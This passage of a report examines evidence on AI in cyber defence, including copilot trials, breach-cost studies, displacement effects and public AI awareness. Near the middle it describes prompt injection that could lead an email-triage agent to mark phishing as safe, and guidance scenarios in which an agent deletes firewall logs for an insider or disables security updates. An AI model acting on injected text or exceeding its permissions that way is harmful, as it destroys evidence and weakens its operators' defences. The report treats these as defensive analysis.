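Britain's plans for AI in cyber defence are far ahead of its use. The NCSC plans to build Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Chismon, whose agency is building it, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reports that a House of Lords committee has criticised the government's preparations and that MPs have warned that the country is unprepared for future threats.

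Forethought urges people outside the US government to prepare for two outcomes if the government remains slow to adopt AI. In one, the federal government becomes largely ineffective, and others have to take over some of its key functions. In the other, it ignores AI until a crisis and then installs advanced systems in a hurry. Officials would then have very little time to apply Chismon's tests, and a change that turned out to be irreversible could affect the systems that pay pensions or direct air traffic.

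## Are organisations that adopt AI for defence safer?

In several controlled trials, AI made security staff faster and often more accurate. There is much less evidence on whether organisations that adopt it suffer fewer attacks or smaller losses. The trials end when an analyst finishes a task, and studies of losses compare organisations that differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

### Trials of security staff

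The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Microsoft ran the main ones, using its own products. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) had participants investigate simulated ransomware and email fraud, half of them with an AI assistant. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) set general IT tasks, such as working out why someone couldn't sign in. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing.

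| Who took part | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 147 security professionals (Edelman and colleagues) | 23% faster | 7% higher |
| 149 security novices (Edelman and colleagues) | 26% faster | 35% higher |
| IT administrators (Bono and Xu) | About 30% faster | About 35% higher |
| 167 security analysts (Bono) | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails caught per minute | 48% to 77% higher |

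The ranges in the last row depend on how accurate the agent is and, for speed, on how many of the emails are malicious.

Novices gained far more accuracy than professionals did. If that carries over to real work, a hospital without a security specialist could benefit more from such a tool than a bank. But Edelman and colleagues warn that their tasks closely matched what the assistant was good at. Novices who used the assistant thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but those without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up. A survey of research on alert overload, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), classes the novice trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product that nobody has independently replicated.

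In the phishing trial, one group got emails in random order and no AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the top of the queue. A third got the same order but didn't know an AI had produced it. Everyone read every email, but Bono calculated the gains as if analysts had skipped those the agent marked as safe, as they would when using the product. Sorting and skipping accounted for about 83% of the improvement in speed, and the agent's explanations accounted for the rest.

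Skipping emails is risky if the agent makes mistakes. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails Bono collected, so he planted some. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that having people check the emails marked as safe has little benefit.

His figures suggest that checking could still be worthwhile. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches 70%. Analysts without AI caught 79%, although the difference was not statistically significant. If analysts also read the emails marked as safe, they would catch 54% of the malicious emails the agent missed, bringing the total to about 81%. But they would have to read many harmless emails, and a rural hospital's IT staff may not have the time.

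### Studies of working security teams

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 that didn't, matched on characteristics such as industry, country and the Microsoft security products they held. The study used data on 95,522 incidents to measure how incident resolution times changed in each group. Adopters showed no clear improvement in the first two months, but by the third they were resolving incidents 30% faster than the comparison group.

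The main analysis included only incidents that staff resolved within 12 hours, which probably left out many of the most serious ones. Extending the limit to two days gave a similar result. Bono and colleagues warn that an organisation might adopt the assistant because its security team just got a bigger budget, so new analysts or training could explain some of the improvement. They also expect the organisations that would benefit most to buy first, so the result would overstate the benefit to everyone else.

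*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, describes 14 months in a university's security centre, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI companion to gather evidence on alerts. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of the time they spent on each alert. That estimate relies on the analysts' memory of how long the work took without AI, and the novices in Microsoft's trial were badly wrong about a similar question.

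Saving time could reduce harm if it means stopping intruders sooner. The insurer Resilience argues from its claims data that outcomes depend far more on how fast an organisation detects and contains an attack than on the number of attempts (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). But an analyst who closes harmless alerts 30% faster will contain a real attack sooner only if they spend the time saved looking for one.

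### Insurance claims and breach costs

Insurers' records reflect actual harm more closely, because policyholders have a reason to report a costly attack even if their monitoring is poor. Coalition insures more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's average claim fell by 19% to $116,000 in 2025. Coalition credits stronger security practices and faster response. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that the average claim at another insurer, At-Bay, reached a record $221,000.

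The two insurers' costs moved in opposite directions, so a change in one insurer's average is weak evidence that any particular defence is working. Neither figure separates policyholders that use AI for security from those that don't.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) compares organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security with organisations that used none. On average, a breach cost the extensive users $1.93 million less. They also identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Ponemon Institute conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsored it and analysed the results.

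The sample consisted of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to a press release (IBM, 2026). Because it included only breached organisations, it can't show whether adopters are breached less often. Suppose a breach costs a non-adopter $5.93 million and an adopter $4 million. If 10% of non-adopters and 15% of adopters have a breach each year, the expected annual loss per organisation is about $600,000 for both groups. Nothing in the study suggests that adopters are breached more often, but the study can't rule that out.

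"AI and automation" is also a broad category that can include software that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. More than half of the organisations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage software flaws, the task Cybersecurity Dive says suits them best. A hospital therefore can't tell from the $1.93 million figure which product, if any, would save it money.

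### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI for security, and their money and staff probably make them safer with or without it. But they also have more data to lose, so their breaches may cost more. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so simply comparing firms that use AI for security with firms that don't could make AI look either better or worse than it is.

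Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) finds that larger companies in Europe and Britain make claims much less often than those in the United States, while small and mid-sized companies claim at about the same rate in all three places. If a study compared large European companies that use AI for defence with large American ones that don't, this regional difference could look like an effect of AI.

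Better detection creates another problem, because an organisation can only report a breach it knows about. In the invented example below, adopters and non-adopters have the same breaches. Both groups notice all the large ones, but non-adopters miss most of the small ones.

| | Non-adopters | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Large breaches, costing $6 million each | 10 | 10 |
| Small breaches, costing $1 million each | 10 | 10 |
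| Small breaches noticed | 2 | 10 |
| Total breaches reported | 12 | 20 |
| Average cost of a reported breach | $5.2 million | $3.5 million |

A researcher who counted breaches would conclude that AI made organisations less safe, while one who compared average costs would find a saving of $1.7 million per breach, nearly as large as IBM's. Yet both groups lost the same amount in total. Some of IBM's difference may well be real, since stopping an intruder two months earlier should limit the damage. The example shows only that better detection could produce much of the difference without reducing harm.

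### What a convincing study would need

The most convincing study would assign the AI to organisations at random. An insurer could offer a free tool to a random half of a group of small policyholders and compare their losses with those of the other half. The comparison would have to include every policyholder who was offered the tool, even those who never switched it on, because otherwise it would be between the more diligent members of one group and everyone in the other.

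The measure of harm shouldn't depend on how well each organisation monitors itself. Insurance claims or days of interrupted service would work fairly well. Ideally, a third group would get the same money to spend on ordinary security. Without that group, the study could show that an AI tool was better than nothing, but not that it was the best use of a small budget.

Only 1.54% of Coalition's policies led to a claim in 2025, so the study would have to be large. If a tool halved that rate, a one-year study would need about 6,000 organisations, split equally between those with and without the tool, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool cut claims by a quarter, the study would need about 28,000. Coalition and At-Bay insure enough organisations to attempt this, but a pilot in one state's rural hospitals would be too small.

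Researchers could get an answer from fewer organisations by hiring testers to attack all of them in the same way. Every organisation would provide a result, and the testers would know about break-ins that the defenders missed. The testers could not reproduce everything a criminal does, especially against a hospital that is treating patients, but they could measure how often they got in and how long they stayed unnoticed.

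### How adopting AI can add exposure

An AI tool can also give attackers a new way in. Cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand set out the dangers of AI agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). Many of these dangers come from giving an agent more permissions than it needs.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation sets up an agent to install patches and lets it change files anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need. The guidance also warns that an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarting it. Both dangers are plausible for a hospital, which would want an agent that could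 install patches and keep its systems running.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, text in a phishing email could cause an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. An agent that sorts suspicious emails has to read such messages. If hidden text made it mark a malicious email as safe, and analysts skipped emails marked safe, nobody on the security team would look at that email. SecurityBrief UK reports that researchers also found a critical prompt-injection flaw in a professional software tool, GitHub's system for running AI agents.

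More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in connected software, such as plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, each at 27%. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the figure doesn't show what share of all adopters will have one that targets AI. It also isn't limited to defensive tools, and could include an attack on a shop's customer service chatbot.

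Staff can expose data without any attacker. For instance, a nurse might paste a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. Alston & Bird report that, according to IBM's study, incidents involving employees' unauthorised use of AI more than doubled in a year, and that many compromised data. Banning AI at work may not prevent this, since these employees were already using it without permission. An approved tool with proper privacy terms might reduce the problem, in which case adopting AI would make the organisation safer.

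A detection tool can also produce more alerts than a small team can check. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Suppose a new tool raises 60 alerts a day, each alert takes ten minutes to check, and a hospital's two IT staff can spare two hours a day between them. They can check 12 alerts. If one of the 60 is a real attack and they choose which alerts to check at random, they have a one-in-five chance of finding it that day. A tool that sorted the same alerts could help a great deal, as one did in the phishing trial. Yet both products would count as AI for security in a survey of adoption.

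The May guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Information Security Buzz reported that Britain's NCSC advised businesses to "learn to walk before you can run".

These limits rule out a lot of security work, because a tool that searches for intruders usually has to read sensitive records. The university's AI companion is a reasonable compromise. It runs on the university's own hardware, so the records stay inside the network, and it has read-only access. Banstola and colleagues say a bad run therefore only wastes an investigation, which seems too optimistic, because an analyst who accepts a mistaken report may close the case on a real attack. The companion reduces that risk by presenting its evidence in the form analysts already use, which makes mistakes easier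 to spot.

### The case for basic controls

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the same five countries, urged leaders to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months. They listed five practical actions:

- Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit who can log in to critical systems, and require strong proof of identity.
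- Test plans for responding to an attack, on the assumption that some will succeed.

None of these actions requires AI, and the agencies acknowledge that they are not new. The agencies also tell defenders to use AI, since attackers already do, and say it can reduce the cost and impact of incidents. But they give no figures for that benefit, and they expect success to come from "getting the basics right" and acting quickly, not from having the most tools.

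New Zealand's NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) similarly calls effective security controls the best defence as AI finds more flaws. Its suggestions include removing unused programs and dividing a network into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. The University of Melbourne's *Why we keep replaying the classics* recommends prompt updates, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication even against an experimental AI worm. The worm, built at the University of Toronto, took over nearly three-quarters of a test network in seven days without human guidance, but it used no futuristic techniques.

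Insurance claims help explain why basic controls may be the better purchase for a small organisation. Help Net Security reports that attackers got in through remote access services in 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. Where At-Bay could identify the entry point, 73% of intrusions came through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to the office from outside. A hospital can patch its VPN and require a second proof of identity to log in. If an attacker still gets in, staff who have practised restoring a backup can recover patient records without paying a ransom.

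Financial fraud was At-Bay's most common type of claim, at 30% of the total, with an average of $285,000 stolen (At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026)). An AI tool that scans servers for flaws would do little about an email asking the accounts department to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. Requiring staff to confirm the change by phoning the supplier on a known number would cost almost nothing.

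These figures show how attackers got in, but not how many attacks basic controls prevented. Organisations with good basic controls also tend to be well run in other ways, so the figures don't prove that these controls work better than AI. But the controls deal directly with common causes of loss, and they don't need someone to examine a stream of new alerts.

### Are the basics fast enough?

The main reply is that basic security may no longer be enough if organisations carry it out at the old speed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC, in its post of 1 December, urged IT teams to patch within hours. Two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, with no deliberately planted flaw to exploit. Few organisations patch that quickly. Expert Insights' *Five Eyes Cyber Agencies Warn AI Is Collapsing the Window* (2026) interprets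 the June statement as a warning that patching alone can't keep pace with AI-assisted attacks.

Monitoring could also become harder. The attack tools that spread in autumn 2026 were easy to detect, but Martin reports that the NCSC has warned future versions may be stealthier. Futurescot reports that the NCSC wants AI agents to eventually detect and contain breaches at machine speed. If attacks become that fast, an organisation that relies on people to read alerts during office hours will often respond too late.

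This reply is strongest for patching and monitoring, where the defender has to act faster than the attacker. It is weaker for controls that are already in place when the attack begins. A second login factor blocks many uses of a stolen password even when no staff are on duty, whether a person or an AI agent is trying it. An AI agent that has taken over the network also cannot reach an offline backup.

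Organisations don't always need AI to patch quickly either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises them to choose suppliers that test security patches properly and release them separately from new features, so that customers can install the patches automatically with little risk. It reserves AI for finding flaws, under human supervision, in code that an organisation writes for its own internet-facing services, and most small organisations don't write such code.

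A school whose print server couldn't be reached from the internet would probably have escaped the August 2026 attacks on print-management software, even without installing any patches.

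## When does one organisation's defence protect others?

A plumbing firm with twenty staff can benefit from defensive AI without choosing it or knowing it exists. Its email provider filters out malicious messages, its laptops install updates overnight, and its bank delays suspicious payments. This indirect protection is the strongest challenge to the adoption claim. Only 3.7% of small firms report using AI for security, but that would matter little if a few suppliers protected everyone else.

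### Protection by default

Automatic updates require very little of customers. After Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, people whose Firefox browsers update automatically only had to restart them to get the fixes. Cloud services require even less of customers, because the provider fixes its own servers and customers can't be left running an outdated version.

Email and cloud providers can compare messages across millions of accounts, so when a few recipients report a phishing email, the provider can remove it from everyone else's inbox. Providers can also change a security setting for all their users at once. In February 2022, Google reported that it had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step login, and that the number of their accounts being compromised had halved. Google gave no comparison group, and it chose accounts that already had a backup way to sign in, so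 their owners may have been more careful than average. Two-step login doesn't need AI, but a provider can introduce an AI filter in the same way.

Banks have long used machine learning to score payments for signs of fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2025* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says that British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two-thirds of the attempted total, while criminals stole £722 million. The true share may be lower, since a criminal who tries the same stolen card several times can add to the blocked total each time. The figures also leave out roughly £450 million that customers sent themselves after being deceived. Banks find these payments harder to stop because the real customer has logged in and wants the money to go through.

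Telephone networks can block calls from abroad that display a false domestic number. This helps someone with an old landline as much as someone with a new smartphone, although the caller can switch to a messaging app that the network doesn't screen.

Managed security firms, which monitor many clients' networks for a fee, are only partly a default, because a clinic has to hire one. It can then share a team of analysts it could never employ alone. If the firm sees a new attack on one client, it can look for the same attack on the others. Its access to so many networks is also a danger, as the ConnectWise compromise showed.

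### Where do blocked attackers go?

A firm's defence can also harm other firms by pushing attackers towards them, which is called displacement. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year on 10,000 similar firms, so each firm has a 10% risk. Then 2,000 firms, which used to suffer 200 of those attacks, become impossible to attack. The risk to the other 8,000 depends on how many of the 200 attacks the criminals redirect to them.

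| What attackers do | Successful attacks | Risk for the 8,000 unprotected firms | Average risk for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all 200 | 1,000 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Replace half | 900 | 11.25% | 9% |
| Replace none | 800 | 10% | 8% |
| Replace none and give up 100 others | 700 | 8.75% | 7% |

If attackers launch as many attacks as before, the defence only moves 200 of them from firms that have it to firms that don't. The unprotected firms benefit only if the total number of attacks falls below 800. That could happen if crime became less profitable. For example, a ransomware gang that lost a fifth of its income might no longer be able to pay its programmers and negotiators.

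How many blocked attacks are displaced onto other targets probably depends on what limits the attackers. When skilled intruders were scarce, a criminal who gave up on a bank had time to attack a clinic. If AI agents are cheap enough to try every target worth the cost of an attempt, the clinic is already under attack, and better defences at the bank make little difference to it. Automation could therefore reduce displacement while raising everyone's starting risk. Some displacement would remain if people still had to negotiate ransoms, because a gang with fewer bank ransoms to negotiate would have more time for clinics.

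### Hidden and visible defences

The best evidence on these effects comes from car theft. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When an owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. Owners with and without the device therefore share the benefit of any fall in thefts.

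Ayres and Levitt found a sharp fall in car theft where Lojack trackers were available, and no appreciable change in other crimes. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper. Police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had a tracker. In Los Angeles, the signals also led them to 53 "chop shops", where thieves took cars apart to sell the parts.

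Car owners who paid for Lojack received less than 10% of its total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional device was about fifteen times its cost, but most of that benefit went to people who hadn't bought one. As a result, too few people bought Lojack, and NBER notes that the discounts some insurers offered were far too small to correct this.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the same device, because Ford installed it free in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records to compare thefts before and after the programme began. It does not use other states as a comparison group, because thieves might have moved there. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the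 same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18% of the thefts the trackers prevented.

If attackers on the 10,000 firms behaved like the Mexican car thieves, they would replace 36 of the 200 lost attacks with attacks on unprotected firms. The unprotected firms' risk would rise from 10% to 10.45%, while the average for all firms would fall to 8.36%. The harm would be fairly small and the benefit large. But a car thief needs some effort to move to another state, whereas an attacker on the internet can target another country by changing an address in a program.

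Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other car models, which suggests that many wanted parts for particular models. Attack code is similarly specific, since code written to break into one print-management program works only against organisations that run that program. When some of them patch it, criminals may therefore turn mostly to those that have not yet patched, wherever they are, rather than to neighbours with different software.

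An attacker can often tell from outside which version of a program a server is running, so patching is a fairly visible defence. It is much harder to tell whether an AI tool is watching the network or whether some of the files are decoys. These hidden defences could protect other organisations as Lojack did, but cheap attacks make that less likely. In the earlier example, an attempt on a weakly defended clinic earns $2,000 on average before costs. Suppose some of these clinics get a hidden defence that stops every attack, and the attacker can't tell which ones. If an attempt costs $1,500, attacking these clinics stops being profitable once a quarter of them are protected. If an attempt costs $200, 90% of them must be protected.

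Lojack also made theft riskier, because it led police to the thief. An intruder in another country has less to fear from the police, but might lose the use of their tools, because a security company that recognises those tools on one network can block them for all its customers. If each failed attempt on a protected clinic cost the attacker $1,000 in ruined tools, protecting 60% of clinics would be enough to make $200 attacks unprofitable. So a defence that identifies the attacker's methods and shares them does more to protect other organisations than one that only blocks the attack.

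There is much less evidence of either effect in cybercrime. When British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, fraud with lost and stolen cards fell, while fraud in online and telephone purchases rose for several years. That looks like displacement, though some of the new fraud would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing quickly. Japan's breach reports from autumn 2026 can't settle the question, because they don't record how well defended the victims were.

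In at least one clear case, a single defender protected strangers. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the malicious program checked for an unregistered web address before it ran. He registered the address, and the program stopped spreading from most newly infected machines. Hospitals that hadn't installed the security patch benefited as much as anyone, but he couldn't recover files that were already locked.

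### Whose effort counts?

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives a more general way of working out whose defence protects whom. Several parties share a system, and each chooses how much effort, *x*, to put into keeping it working. The chance that the system works, *P*, rises with a combined measure of effort, *F*. A party that values the working system at *v* and pays *c* for each unit of effort can expect to gain:

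*P*(*F*) × *v* − *c* × *x*

Much depends on how individual efforts combine into *F*. Varian compares the parties to people building a city's walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work put into it, *F* is the sum of their efforts. If attackers climb over the lowest point, *F* is the smallest effort, which Varian calls the "weakest link" case. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, *F* is the largest effort, or "best shot".

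The table shows the difference for a hypothetical system shared by a bank that puts in 9 units of effort, a hospital that puts in 3 and a clinic that puts in 1.

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| The bank adds 3 units | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| The clinic adds 3 units | 16 | 3 | 9 |

Finding a flaw in shared software is close to the best-shot case. Once one capable team has found and fixed it, everyone who gets the update benefits, as with Project Glasswing's repairs to widely used code. The clinic has no reason to search the same code with a worse tool. Reporting phishing emails is nearer to total effort, because each report adds a little training data for the provider's filter. Organisations that accept one another's logins are a weakest-link case, because an intruder who gets into the clinic can use its login to reach the bank.

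Varian also works out how much effort each party would choose. With total effort or best shot, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others rely on it. That party still does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. Sometimes another party could do the work more cheaply. For example, a bank with a lot to lose might pay to inspect an open-source library that its maintainers could inspect for less.

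In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone, so the bank gains nothing by doing more than the clinic. Larger groups tend to be less reliable, because each new member could be weaker than all the existing ones. Under total effort, larger groups tend to be more reliable, because a new member might be better at the work than anyone so far. A hospital can therefore gain from sharing software with thousands of other organisations but lose from sharing logins with them.

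Paying for another organisation's security can make sense in the weakest-link case. A bank that has already protected its own systems might gain more protection by improving the clinic's login than by buying another AI tool.

### When a neighbour's weakness discourages defence

A weak partner can also make an organisation's own defence seem pointless. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study this mainly through airlines. An airline can check every bag from its own passengers, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. Kunreuther and Heal find that when all the parties are alike, there are two stable outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks: everyone invests in protection, or nobody does. In an earlier version, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) put computer security in the same class of problem.

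Suppose a breach would cost a hospital $1 million. The hospital faces a 20% chance of a direct break-in unless it protects itself, which removes that risk. Each unprotected partner connected to its network adds a separate 10% chance of a break-in through that partner, whatever the hospital does. The hospital can lose its records only once, so its own protection is worth less when attackers might get in through a partner anyway.

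| Unprotected partners | Chance of a break-in through a partner | Value of the hospital's own protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $200,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $180,000 |
| 10 | 65% | $70,000 |
| 20 | 88% | $24,000 |

If protection costs $190,000 and the hospital has one partner in the same position, each should buy it only if the other does. Each pays $190,000 if both buy, but has a 28% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $280,000 if neither does. Both would be better off protected, but neither has reason to buy first. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that getting everyone to invest takes regulation, taxes or coordination, for instance through an industry association.

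In the model, persuading one party to invest can make it worthwhile for others to follow. But the model may exaggerate how helpless the hospital is. A hospital can limit which systems a partner's login reaches, or require a second proof of identity when the partner logs in. These measures reduce the risk from a careless partner even if the partner never improves.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems

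In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral showed that a supplier's software can expose even a leading AI developer. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. Cathedral, founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws.

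According to Cathedral, the agents found a way in in less than 12 hours. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) quotes Cathedral's report as describing the result as a wake-up call for every American company, because flaws in ordinary business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations.

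Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these systems held some business contacts and basic account records, but that the researchers never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (a model's trained parameters). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

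The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved and what the test proved. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, relays Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so both have reasons to present the test in their own favour. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he described the risk from connected outside software as a problem for everyone.

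Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. If so, this was displacement within a single organisation, since the testers moved to a weaker target because the first was well defended. It also fits Varian's weakest-link case, because flaws in suppliers' tools let someone in even though Anthropic had some of the strongest models available. Anthropic's monitoring seems to have limited the damage, but a clinic with nobody watching its network would not have had that protection.

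Anthropic's response may have protected others too. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and that Cathedral had also notified the suppliers. If the fixes went to all the suppliers' customers, they also protected companies that had never heard of Cathedral, whose software presumably had the same flaws until then.

Shared AI software can spread exposure in the same way. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed in late November. A company that connects an AI assistant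 to its records through such software can't fully protect itself by choosing a better model.

### Who falls outside the defaults?

People with old devices lose default protection when the manufacturer stops sending updates. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so owners who want further security fixes have to join an extended programme or move to a newer system. Phones and home routers can keep working for years after their last update. Google's automatic enrolment also left out people without a backup way to sign in, some of whom may have needed help most.

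Unsupported software can become more dangerous when suppliers get better at fixing their current products. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and an older version may contain the same flaw. If AI helps a supplier fix ten times as many flaws in its new version, attackers get ten times as many hints about flaws in the old version, which will never be patched. The fixes protect customers who have upgraded but increase the risk to others, such as a hospital whose imaging machine only works with the old version.

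Custom systems, such as a council's own housing database, get no help from even the best defensive work done elsewhere. An AI scanner could be especially valuable for these systems, if the council has the code and someone who can repair it. The claim that AI adoption shapes who is protected is therefore probably strongest for organisations with unusual systems, since they get the least protection from other organisations' adoption.

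Customers of small providers may get weaker default protection. A local email company sees fewer phishing messages than Google does and has fewer people to study them, and a small bank has fewer past frauds to learn from. Either can buy filtering from a larger supplier, but customers usually can't tell whether it has. A family that chose its internet company on price could have much weaker protection than the family next door, and might find out only after losing money.

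## What do surveys show about public awareness of AI?

People whose bank, email provider or phone company protects them poorly have to rely more on their own knowledge. A retired teacher, for example, might have heard about AI on the news but never used it. She might worry that it will take her grandson's job but not know that criminals can use it to copy his voice, and she might have no plan for a call in which he seems to beg for bail money. A pollster could record that she is aware of AI and worried about it without learning anything about whether she would fall for such a call.

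Surveys can measure five separate things: whether people have heard of AI, use it, worry about it, know about a particular threat, and know how to respond to that threat. There is plenty of good data on the first three and much less on the last two.

### Who has heard of AI?

Nearly all US adults have heard or read about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, 48% "a little" and 3% "nothing at all". In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, 26% had heard a lot and 15% had heard nothing.

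The answers measure how much people remember hearing about AI, not how much they understand. This table of Pew's figures shows larger gaps on more specific questions.

| Group | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing about AI | Heard nothing about chatbots | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 61% | 3% | 5% | 66% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 52% | 3% | 7% | 61% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 43% | 2% | 11% | 42% |
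| Ages 65 and over | 36% | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Lower income | 44% | 6% | 20% | 41% |
| Middle income | 47% | 2% | 10% | 49% |
| Upper income | 60% | 1% | 4% | 66% |

At least 24% of people aged 65 and over had heard of AI but not of chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, the examples given in the survey question. More men than women had heard a lot about AI (55% versus 41%).

Pew Research Center's international work shows that people with more education have generally heard more about AI, though its American table doesn't break awareness down by education. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause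 Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported growing awareness in a survey of 37 countries.

### Use without training

The National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe surveyed more than 6,500 people in seven countries (*65% Now Use AI, but Majority Remain Untrained on Risks*, 2025). Of those who used AI, 58% had received no training on security or privacy risks, according to ASIS's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*.

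The next edition, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), surveyed 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore. It found that 80% used AI and 56% of those users were untrained. Training had become slightly more common among users, but the number of users had grown much faster, so untrained users rose from about 38% of everyone surveyed to 45%. Some of this change may have occurred because the 2026 edition dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore.

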